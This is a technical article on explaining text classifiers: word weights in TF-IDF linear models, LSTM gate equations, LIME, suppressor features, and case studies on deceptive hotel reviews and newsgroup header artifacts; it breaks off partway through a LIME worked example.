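# Explaining linear text classifiers and LSTM networks: word weights, LIME and the cost of explaining the deeper model

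## Linear text classifiers, LSTMs and the two kinds of explanation

Text classification is the task of giving a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or one of twenty news topics. Most systems learn from examples. People label thousands of texts by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its labels mostly agree with theirs. People who use these systems, such as courts, hospitals or engineers fixing a mistake, often also need to know why a text got its label.

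How hard it is to explain a classifier's decision depends on the model. A linear classifier has a weight for each word and decides by a weighted sum, so anyone can inspect it by printing the list of weights. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. It can learn that "not bad" is praise, which single-word weights cannot express. But it has no such list of weights, so explaining it requires a separate procedure, such as LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which deletes words at random and measures how the output changes.

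### From a review to a score

A linear classifier needs a fixed-length row of numbers as input. The simplest way to get one from a text is to count its words and discard their order, which is called a bag of words. For the restaurant review "Good food, not bad, not expensive", the counts are two for "not" and one each for "bad", "expensive", "food" and "good". The review "Bad food, not good, not expensive" has exactly the same counts, so a classifier that uses only the counts must give both reviews the same label and gets one of them wrong.

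Real rows are much longer. *Feature extraction*, a page in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, estimates that 10,000 short texts will contain about 100,000 different words, of which each text uses 100 to 1,000. Nearly all entries in a row are therefore zero. A word that never occurred in the training texts has no column, so the classifier ignores it.

Raw counts also give common words too much influence. TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying each count by a factor that grows as the word gets rarer in the collection. In scikit-learn's default version the factor for a word $t$ is

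$$\text{idf}(t) = \ln\frac{1+n}{1+\text{df}(t)} + 1$$

where $n$ is the number of texts in the collection and $\text{df}(t)$ the number that contain the word. The last step divides every entry by the length of the whole vector (the square root of the sum of squares), so that long reviews do not get bigger numbers than short ones.

Suppose the collection has 99 reviews, and suppose training has produced the weights below. All the figures are illustrative.

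| Word | Count | Reviews with the word | idf | TF-IDF | Weight | Weight × TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 1 | 19 | 2.61 | 0.475 | −2.0 | −0.95 |
| expensive | 1 | 9 | 3.30 | 0.601 | −1.0 | −0.60 |
| food | 1 | 49 | 1.69 | 0.308 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| good | 1 | 39 | 1.92 | 0.348 | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| not | 2 | 79 | 1.22 | 0.445 | −0.5 | −0.22 |

The score $z = w \cdot x + b$ is the sum of the table's last column plus a constant $b$, the bias. With $b = 0.2$, the score is −1.01 + 0.2 = −0.81. This positive review gets a negative score because "bad" subtracts 0.95 and "expensive" subtracts 0.60, and "not" cannot reverse either contribution in a sum.

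Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well partly solves this, because "not bad" then gets its own column and its own weight. But the vocabulary becomes far larger, and in "not at all bad" no pair contains both "not" and "bad".

A linear classifier is linear in its TF-IDF values but only approximately linear in the words themselves, because the divisor in the last TF-IDF step depends on every word in the review. Deleting "expensive", for example, raises the entry for "bad" from 0.475 to 0.593. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, note that deleting many words can change this divisor drastically.

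Logistic regression turns the score into a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of −0.81 gives a probability of 0.31, below one half, so the label is "negative". The score is the logarithm of the odds of a positive label, so each entry in the last column multiplies those odds by its exponential. The −0.95 for "bad" multiplies them by $e^{-0.95}$, or about 0.39.

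Features need not be single words, and unless they have similar ranges, the size of a weight is a poor guide to its effect on a given text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, score a film review on six hand-designed features and get $z = 0.833$, a probability of 0.70. One feature records whether the word "no" occurs, with weight −1.2, and another is the logarithm of the review's length, with weight 0.7. The weight for "no" is larger in magnitude, but the length feature has the value 4.19 in this review, so it adds 2.93 to the score, while "no" subtracts only 1.2.

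A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes the same kind of score but uses only its sign. Training a logistic regression finds weights that make the correct labels probable, whereas training an SVM finds the boundary with the widest margin, the greatest distance to the nearest training texts on either side. In lecture slides, Moore (2001) gives the intuition that a small error in the position of such a boundary is least likely to cause a misclassification. The distance of a text from the boundary is $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$, which ranks texts by how clear-cut they are but is not a probability. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* describes how to produce a probability with an extra, computationally intensive five-fold cross-validation. This matters for explanation because LIME, as Mardaoui and Garreau describe it, fits its imitation to the probability of a class, not to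 the label. The SVM's weights, however, are as easy to read as those of logistic regression.

### What an LSTM computes

An LSTM starts from a vector of learned numbers for each word, its embedding $x_t$. It keeps two further vectors as it moves through the text: a cell state $c_t$, which is the memory, and a hidden state $h_t$, which is the part of the memory it passes on. Both start at zero. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, set out the computation in seven equations, of which three are gates:

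$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

Each gate is a row of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current word and the previous hidden state. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much new material enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory the network passes on. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, compare a gate to a mask: values near 1 let the matching entry through almost unchanged, and values near 0 all but erase it. The new material itself is the candidate update,

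$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The network then adds the gated new material to what survives of the old memory, with $\odot$ standing for multiplication entry by entry:

$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$

To get the new hidden state, it squeezes the memory into the range from −1 to 1 with tanh and applies the output gate:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

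After the last word, $T$, the network gives each of the $C$ classes a score, $z_j = u_j \cdot h_T$, where $u_j$ holds the weights that class $j$ puts on the entries of the final hidden state. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_C}}$$

That last step is logistic regression for several classes, so an LSTM also ends in a linear classifier, but one whose features are the unnamed entries of $h_T$ rather than words. In the network that Murdoch and colleagues trained on film reviews, embeddings had 300 entries and hidden states had 168. By the equations above, the gates and the candidate update then contain 315,168 trained numbers, none of which is specific to a particular word.

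Two things make it hard to trace the output back to words. One is that the network multiplies quantities which each depend on several words. Imagine a single memory entry that tracks sentiment, and suppose the candidate update for "bad" is −0.8. After "was", the input gate stands at 0.9 and the memory falls by 0.72. After "not", the gate stands at 0.1 and the memory falls by only 0.08. The difference of 0.64 comes from the two words together, and the equations do not fix how to divide it between them. Algebra shows the same thing. Split the gate and the update each into a part from the current word ($x$) and a part from the earlier context ($h$), and the product is

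$$(i_x + i_h)(g_x + g_h) = i_x g_x + i_x g_h + i_h g_x + i_h g_h$$

The two middle terms are interactions, effects that neither the word nor its context has alone. The split itself is a convention, because $\sigma$ and tanh are nonlinear and can be separated into parts in more than one way.

The other difficulty is that the state depends on every earlier word. Unrolling the memory update from the first word to the last gives

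$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s \Big) \odot i_t \odot g_t$$

This sum has one term per word, like the linear classifier's, but each term also depends on other words. The factors $i_t$ and $g_t$ depend on all the words up to and including position $t$, and the forget gates that follow depend on later words too. If a forget gate stays at 0.9 for twenty words, about 12 percent of an entry is left at the end, so a word's contribution also depends on the length and content of the text after it. Many LSTM classifiers add a second network that reads the text backwards, so its factors at position $t$ already depend on the later words.

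### Both models in 2026

Transformers, networks in which each word draws on other words directly through attention instead of through a running memory, have replaced LSTMs in most text work. *Clusters are All You Need* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-trained transformers such as BERT as dominant, and BERT outperforms both the TF-IDF model and the LSTMs on all five of its topic datasets. The August 2026 release of Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, keeps logistic regression in its first volume and puts LSTMs in the second, among advanced topics. Large language models now use recurrence again. According to *M²RNN* (2026), production models commonly have one attention layer for every seven recurrent layers. These recurrent layers are newer designs such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, not LSTMs, but they also have a fixed-size memory, and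 *LiveMem* (2026) describes a decay gate in Gated DeltaNet for rapid forgetting. Linear classifiers are still used as baselines because they need little compute, and they sometimes score close to transformers. In *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety classifier, logistic regression on TF-IDF scored 0.868 on validation texts against 0.911 for a fine-tuned transformer. Linear classifiers are also used on top of language models. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), a language model marks which of a list of features each text has, and logistic regression weighs the marks, so its coefficients stay readable.

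### Kinds of explanation

*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (2019), a comparison of text classifiers, distinguishes built-in from post-hoc importance. A built-in explanation comes from the model's own parts, like the −0.95 for "bad" in the table above. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, such as blanking out "bad", running the LSTM again and recording the change in its output. Some post-hoc methods need no access to the model's internals (*Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, 2021), so they work on linear classifiers as well as LSTMs.

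Some LSTMs also offer a built-in explanation. They combine their hidden states using attention weights, which give each word a share of the total. Murdoch and colleagues object that this share has no direction, so it can mark "bad" as important without showing which class the word favoured. Not every linear classifier is readable in practice, either. To save memory, some systems use a hashing scheme that assigns words to columns without storing which word went where. The scikit-learn documentation warns that this makes the model harder to inspect, since the weights can no longer be matched directly to words.

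Explanations can also be local or global. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) calls an explanation local if it covers a single prediction and global if it covers the model's predictive reasoning as a whole. The weight of −2.0 for "bad" is global because it applies to every review, while the −0.95 is local to this one. In a linear classifier, multiplying the global weight by the word's value in a review gives the local score. No such calculation connects the two in an LSTM, where "bad" may get a strongly negative score in one review and a score near zero in the next. The average of those scores would not describe the word's effect in either review.

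The most troublesome distinction is between faithful and plausible explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. If a classifier gives "Tuesday" a large positive weight because of some accident in its training reviews, an explanation that names "Tuesday" is faithful but implausible. For the opposite case, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they would learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, but the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve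 human judgement. They also warn against assuming that built-in explanations are faithful, citing attention weights, whose faithfulness later work questioned.

Explanations of a linear model can be checked against a right answer. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) states that a feature's score should agree with the feature's value times its weight. For an LSTM, researchers have to rely on indirect tests, such as erasing the words that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

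Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation, since any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or even for a given group of inputs. That seems the right way to judge word scores for an LSTM. Highlighting single words assumes that each contributes independently, which is false for a network that has learned what "not bad" means. In a review without negation or similar constructions, the same scores may be faithful enough to be useful.

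## Deceptive hotel reviews: reading the word weights of a linear classifier

Hotels profit from fake praise, and people are bad at recognising it. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, trained linear classifiers that recognised it with almost 90 percent accuracy, then treated the weights as evidence of how liars write. The weights show exactly how such a classifier arrives at a label, but it is much less clear that they show how liars write. Much of the trouble with "interpretable" linear models comes from confusing these two questions.

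### The reviews and the classifier

The dataset contains 800 five-star reviews of 20 popular Chicago hotels, half of them fake. For the fakes, Ott and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They paid one dollar per review and accepted only one from each worker. Each worker received a hotel's name and website and was asked to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department, for a boss who wanted a realistic and favourable fake review.

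The genuine reviews came from 6,977 TripAdvisor posts about the same hotels. The researchers discarded reviews that had fewer than five stars, were not in English, were very short or came from first-time authors, who seemed more likely to be spammers. From the remaining 2,124, they picked 400 similar in length to the fakes. Every hotel has 20 reviews of each kind, so the hotel does not help predict the label. *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Ott, Cardie and Hancock, 2013) later added fake negative reviews using a similar procedure.

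On the 2011 data, a linear SVM reached the following accuracies, always on hotels that were absent from its training texts:

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frequencies of parts of speech | 73.0% |
| 80 LIWC categories | 76.8% |
| Single words | 88.4% |
| Words and pairs | 89.6% |
| Words, pairs and triples | 89.0% |
| Words, pairs and LIWC categories | 89.8% |

LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) is a program that sorts about 4,500 keywords into categories such as family or positive emotion. It adds almost nothing to words and pairs, and the difference of 0.2 points is not statistically significant. Word pairs add only about a point to single words, so ignoring word order costs little on this task. (Three students who judged a sample of the reviews scored between 53 and 62 percent.)

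Ott and colleagues list the 15 features with the largest weights in each direction for the 89.8 percent model. "Chicago" is the strongest sign of a fake review, followed by "my" and "hotel". Lower-weighted signs include "luxury", "experience", "Hilton", "business", "vacation", "I", "spa" and "my husband". The strongest sign of a genuine review is a hyphen. Other signs of a genuine review include "on", "location", "floor", "bathroom", "small", "helpful", parentheses and the dollar sign.

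The researchers argued that genuine reviewers describe concrete and spatial details, whereas liars find such details hard to invent and write about things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. Earlier psychology research had found that liars avoid "I" to distance themselves from the lie, but here "I" was among the best signs of a fake. The researchers speculated that the workers stressed their own presence to sound credible.

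### From a weight to a change in the odds

The published list ranks the words without giving their weights, so the weights in the table below are invented. They are for a hypothetical logistic regression in which each feature is 1 if the word occurs in the review and 0 otherwise, and positive weights favour "deceptive". The example review is "Luxury in Chicago, but a small bathroom". Words not in the table have zero weight.

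| Term | Weight | Value in this review | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| chicago | +1.5 | 1 | +1.5 |
| bathroom | −1.1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| small | −0.7 | 1 | −0.7 |
| luxury | +0.4 | 1 | +0.4 |
| bias | +0.2 | | +0.2 |

The score is 0.3, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 0.57 for "deceptive". Removing "Chicago" would lower the score to −1.2 and the probability to 0.23, which would change the label. The odds would fall from 1.35 to 0.30, a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

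That factor is the same in every review, but the change in probability varies. In a review that scores 3 without the word, adding "Chicago" raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.99. This is why researchers usually report such weights as changes in log-odds. For example, *Dementia Through Different Eyes* (2025) models which texts get the label "Dementia" and reports a log-odds coefficient of 2.16 for the presence of disfluencies. With everything else held constant, their presence multiplies the odds of that label by about 8.7.

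It is hard to change one feature of a text while holding the others constant. In the best hotel classifier, the word "husband" counts towards its own feature, towards word pairs such as "my husband" and towards LIWC's family category. Deleting the word changes all of these at once, so its effect is the sum of several contributions.

As in the restaurant example, the weight column is the global explanation and the contribution column is the local one. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* treats even an SVM's coefficients as local explanations, because the paper ranks only the words that occur in the review being explained.

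### Words that occur together

This arithmetic is exact for one trained model, but different weights could have produced the same predictions. Suppose "husband" always occurs in the phrase "my husband" in the training reviews, so that the columns for the word and the phrase are identical. Then only the sum of their two weights affects the score. If the best sum is 1, the weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 5 and −4.

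Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that most training procedures include to prevent overfitting, determines which of these splits training produces. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.5 for the even split, 1 for the one-sided split and 41 for the last option, so it divides the weight evenly. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the absolute values, which is 1 for both the even and the one-sided split, so training may keep one feature and drop the other. The same evidence can look like two moderately important features, or like one important feature and one irrelevant one.

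Real features rarely coincide perfectly, but strong correlation is enough to cause trouble. For linear regression with standardised features, Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, give the L2-regularised weights as

$$\hat{w} = (C + \alpha I)^{-1} r$$

where $C$ contains the correlations between features, $r$ each feature's correlation with the target, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. Take two words that correlate with each other at 0.95 and with the label "fake" at 0.50 and 0.45 (again invented numbers). The formula gives:

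| Penalty $\alpha$ | Weight of word 1 | Weight of word 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | −0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The second word is more common in fake reviews than in genuine ones, yet without a penalty its weight points towards "genuine". With a strong penalty, the two words look almost equally important. Logistic regression and SVMs have no such simple formula, but an L2 penalty pulls the weights of correlated features together in those models too.

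Sharma and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They predicted the temperature at which materials become superconducting from 81 features, including the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses. These two features are nearly interchangeable, and both correlate with the temperature in the same direction, but their weights had opposite signs. Overfitting was not the cause, since the model explained 73.5 percent of the variance on test data and 73.8 percent on training data. Training on a larger sample made the weights more stable but left the reversed signs, which an L2 penalty mostly removed. However, the pattern of weights can change drastically with the strength of the penalty while accuracy barely changes, so the usual practice of choosing the penalty by accuracy may not give the most interpretable weights. Word pairs create the same problem in text, because every review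 that contains "my husband" also contains "husband".

The scikit-learn documentation page *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* shows how odd the interpretation of a weight can be. In its model of wages from 1985, age has a negative weight, although older workers in the data earn more. The weight describes the effect of age with experience and education held fixed. But in the rows shown on the page, experience is exactly age minus years of schooling minus six, so nobody could get older while the other two stayed the same. Retraining the model on different parts of the data sometimes swapped the signs of the weights for age and experience.

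The features in this example also differ in scale. The weight is −0.117 for not belonging to a union and −0.031 for each year of age, but age varies over decades, while union membership is either 0 or 1. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature makes the two comparable, and by this measure age is about eight times as important.

With text, TF-IDF does some of this rescaling. In the restaurant example, the rarity factor was 3.30 for "expensive" and 1.22 for "not". Once the counts are multiplied by these factors, a weight 3.3 times smaller gives "expensive" the same effect as before, while the weight for "not" shrinks only 1.2 times, so the two words could change places in a list sorted by weight. Contributions are safer to compare than weights, because multiplying a weight by its feature value cancels the change in scale. Regularisation complicates this, since it penalises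 the larger weights that small-valued features need.

### Words that cancel noise

A word can also get a large weight even if it is equally common in both classes. For example, reviewers might write "luxury" once if the hotel is upmarket and once more if they are faking, but write "concierge" once if the hotel is upmarket, whether or not they are faking. If each hotel has as many genuine reviews as fake ones, "concierge" is equally common in both.

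| Review | "luxury" | "concierge" | "luxury" minus "concierge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, plain hotel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine, upmarket hotel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fake, plain hotel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake, upmarket hotel | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A single "luxury" is ambiguous, but weights of +1 for "luxury" and −1 for "concierge" classify every review correctly. The −1 only subtracts the part of the "luxury" count that comes from the hotel. It doesn't mean that honest reviewers are more likely to mention the concierge. Statisticians call a feature like "concierge" a suppressor.

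An irrelevant feature can even get the largest weight. In an example by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, two classes have the average values (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) on two features, so the second feature does not distinguish them at all. Within each class the features have the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

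The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the difference between the class averages, which here is (1, 2), so the irrelevant feature gets twice the weight of the relevant one. Because the covariance is negative, the second feature tends to go down when noise pushes the first up, and adding twice the second feature cancels much of the noise. The variance within each class falls from 1.02 to 0.42, and the correlation with the label rises from 0.83 to 0.92.

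Their correction is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the whole dataset, $\Sigma_x$. This gives a quantity proportional to the covariance between each feature and the classifier's score. Pooling the two classes adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the variance of the first feature, so

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

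and the irrelevant feature drops out. In the hotel example, if all four kinds of review are equally common, the correction gives 0.25 for "luxury" and 0 for "concierge".

Haufe and colleagues also tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 features, where they knew which features carried the signal. The weights of an unregularised logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern. L1 regularisation raised this to 0.65 and L2 to 0.76, while the corrected patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. Large weights on irrelevant features recurred from one simulation to the next, so a stable weight doesn't prove that the feature is relevant.

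The corrected weights, however, no longer describe how the classifier works. "Concierge" gets a zero even though the classifier depends on the word. The −1 also reflects a real pattern: among reviews with exactly one "luxury", all those that mention the concierge are genuine and all the others are fake. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppressors as collider bias, in which two independent causes (here the faking and the type of hotel) become associated once one holds fixed something that both influence. The paper also argues that measures which consider one feature at a time are insufficient.

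Haufe, Wilming and colleagues extend the criticism beyond linear models in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026). LIME, SHAP and several other methods also assign importance to suppressors. Tests that delete a feature and measure the loss of accuracy do the same, since deleting "concierge" would make the classifier worse. They conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose.

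Whether this counts against an explanation seems to depend on what the reader wants to know. An explanation of which words affect the classifier's output would be unfaithful if it omitted "concierge". But the criticism applies to readers who infer that the word is more common in one class, as most people do when they read a list of words under the heading "deceptive". It is unclear how often suppressors matter in text. The 2013 evidence came from simulations and from brain recordings, in which neighbouring sensors pick up much of the same noise. Most pairs of words seldom occur together in short reviews, so the effect is probably weaker there.

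### Thousands of weights

Even stable weights may be too numerous to explain anything. *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson, 2021) extracts features from 4,168 smartphone reviews, and its counts imply about 6,900 word stems and 70,000 pairs before filtering. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) considers a strict standard of transparency, under which a person should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. By that standard, a linear model with enough features is less transparent than a small neural network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, likewise argues that users cannot be expected to understand a prediction if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if they can inspect every weight.

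One answer is that people do not need to grasp the whole model if they can understand each part separately. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defends linear models this way, because the size and sign of a weight directly indicate the feature's contribution. A weight does show how the feature contributes to the score, but it does not reliably show how the feature relates to the class when features are correlated or act as suppressors. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

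A single review also contains only a few of the words in the vocabulary. The fake hotel reviews averaged 116 words, so a local explanation has at most a couple of hundred entries, counting word pairs. That is still too many to read, and people usually look at the top ten. But a truncated list can suggest the opposite label from the one the classifier chose. Suppose ten words contribute +0.2 each and a hundred others contribute −0.03 each. The total is −1, so the label is "genuine", although every word in the top ten favours "deceptive".

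Sparse models avoid this problem because L1 regularisation sets most weights to exactly zero, and the short list that remains is the whole model. The loss in accuracy can be small. On the hotel reviews, *Many Faces of Feature Importance* reports 84.4 percent for an SVM with L1 regularisation and 86.3 percent with L2, on a test set of a few hundred reviews. LIME applies the same idea to single predictions, using an L1 penalty to select a fixed number of words for the explanation.

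However, L1 regularisation shortens the list partly by dropping one of two correlated features, so a missing word may be just as informative as one that stayed. A feature with a non-zero weight in a sparse model may still be a suppressor, as Haufe and colleagues point out. For debugging a spam filter, the benefit of a short and complete list probably outweighs these defects. But in a study of how liars write, the list is a poor basis for concluding that a word does not matter.

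### Lying, or never having seen the hotel

The hotel classifier has a more basic problem as evidence about lying. Its fake and genuine reviews differ in at least two ways besides deception. The genuine reviews come from TripAdvisor, while the fake ones were written by Mechanical Turk workers, who were not required to have stayed at the hotel. The classifier will assign a weight to any word that reflects one of these differences, even if the word has nothing to do with deception.

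Soldner and colleagues measured how much this can matter. They asked smartphone owners on a crowd-work platform to write honest or dishonest reviews of their own phones, had other participants invent reviews of phones they did not own, and collected reviews by verified buyers from Amazon. They could then vary the differences between the two classes:

| Differences between the two classes | Accuracy |
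|---|---|
| Honesty only | 60–70% |
| Honesty and ownership | 66–74% |
| Honesty and source | 84–87% |
| Honesty, ownership and source | 88% |

The last row matches the design of the hotel dataset, and its accuracy is close to the hotel classifier's. The comparison is loose, because these are phone reviews classified by an ensemble of decision trees, but it suggests that much of the hotel classifier's accuracy may come from recognising where a review was written. Soldner and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a classifier had modest success with reviews of products the writers did not know, but performed at about chance on lies about products they did know.

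"Bathroom", "small" and "floor" may therefore be signs that the writer had been in the building rather than that the review is honest, since a guest who hated the hotel and lied about it could also mention all three. "Chicago" is a natural word for someone working from a hotel's name and website. The theory that liars struggle with spatial detail does not obviously explain why a hyphen is the best sign of honesty, whereas a difference in writing habits between two websites easily could.

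The weights remain a reliable guide to the classifier itself. With the invented weights above, a dishonest hotel could delete "Chicago" from a fake review and cut the odds of a "deceptive" label by a factor of 4.5, although the review would still be fake. Lipton describes a more dangerous case in which a model predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent treatment would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

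Even with better data, the weights would still be somewhat hard to interpret, since the relation between words and honesty is unlikely to be a simple sum. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) shows that when the true relation is nonlinear, a coefficient in ordinary linear regression is a weighted average of the feature's effects in different circumstances, but only if the feature has a linear relation to the other features. Otherwise, the coefficient is biased even as an average. The 60 to 70 percent accuracy that remained when only honesty differed suggests that lying leaves some trace in the wording of phone reviews. We cannot tell from the hotel weights which words carry such a trace, because every fake review in the 2011 data also came from a different source from the genuine ones.

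## The newsgroups classifier: how LIME works on text

The word weights for the hotel reviews gave some sign that the two classes differed in more than honesty. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar flaw in a collection of newsgroup posts, but the classifier they examined has no word weights. Their method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one post and shows that model's weights instead.

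### A header line that gives away the label

The posts come from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 18,000 messages from internet discussion groups on 20 topics. Ribeiro and colleagues trained an SVM on single words to separate the atheism group from the Christianity group, and it labelled 94 percent of held-out posts correctly.

This SVM is not linear. It uses a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures how similar two texts are, and it gives a post $x$ the score

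$$s(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} + b$$

where $x_i$ is a training post, $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on its class, $\alpha_i$ is a learned weight, and $\gamma$ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. The learned weights belong to training posts instead of words. A word's effect also depends on the rest of the post, because all the words enter the distance together.

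For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the most important words. The first two come from the header line "NNTP-Posting-Host", which names the computer that sent the message, and "Re" marks a reply. "Posting" occurs in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those are in the atheism class.

Held-out accuracy could not reveal this, because the held-out posts have the same headers. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post about the method, reports that "Posting" occurs in almost 20 percent of the test posts but only twice in the Christianity group. The standard test set has 319 atheism posts and 398 Christian ones, according to ELI5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial for a Python library that shows what classifiers have learned. A classifier could therefore use this word alone to identify roughly two fifths of the atheism posts with almost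 no errors.

Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to test the classifier on texts without such headers. They also removed many of the unhelpful features by hand and trained a "cleaned" version of the SVM.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would score 50 percent on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little about religion that carried over. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would still have picked it over the cleaned version, which did better on the web pages. The cleaned version also lost almost 20 points, probably because web pages differ from newsgroup posts in more than their headers.

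### From one post to a short list of words

LIME records which words of a post are present. A post with $d'$ different words becomes $x'$, a row of $d'$ ones, and an altered version becomes $z'$, in which a zero marks each deleted word. LIME turns each row back into a text $z$, which the classifier processes in its usual way, whether with TF-IDF or word embeddings. Because the classifier receives only text, the same procedure works on both an SVM and an LSTM.

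To produce each altered version, LIME draws a random number of words to keep, then chooses that many at random. It repeats this $N$ times, where $N$ defaults to 5,000 according to the Python package's documentation. The classifier $f$ returns a probability $f(z)$ for each version $z$. If there are more than two classes, LIME explains each class separately.

Versions that keep most of the post are better evidence about the original prediction, so they count for more. Each gets a proximity weight

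$$\pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $D$ is the distance from the original post and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls. For text, LIME uses the cosine distance. If a version lacks $s$ of the $d'$ words, its row is at a cosine distance of $1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d'}$ from the row of ones, so only the proportion of deleted words matters.

LIME then looks for a simple model that imitates $f$ on these versions. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the surrogate $g$ that minimises the sum of two terms:

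$$\min_{g \in G} \; \big[ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \big]$$

The surrogate that reaches this minimum is the explanation of post $x$, and $G$ is the set of allowed surrogate models. For text these are linear models $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$, with one weight per word. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate imitates the classifier near the post:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z) \, \big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

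The last term, $\Omega(g)$, measures complexity. It is zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ words and infinite if it uses more, which rules out longer explanations.

Trying every set of $K$ words would take far too long, so the original algorithm selects $K$ words with the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, and then finds their weights by weighted least squares. By default, the Python package instead adds one word at a time for explanations of up to six words. For longer explanations, it fits a model to all the words and keeps those with the largest weights. In both cases, it then computes the final weights with ridge regression, which adds an L2 penalty.

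A post with only three words, "Posting", "Host" and "God", is small enough to work through. Suppose the classifier gives atheism a probability of 0.90 if at least one header word is present and 0.30 if neither is, and subtracts 0.05 if "God" is present. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the eight possible versions are:

| Words kept | Probability of atheism | Distance | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting, Host, God | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
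| Posting, Host | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Posting, God | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| Host, God | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
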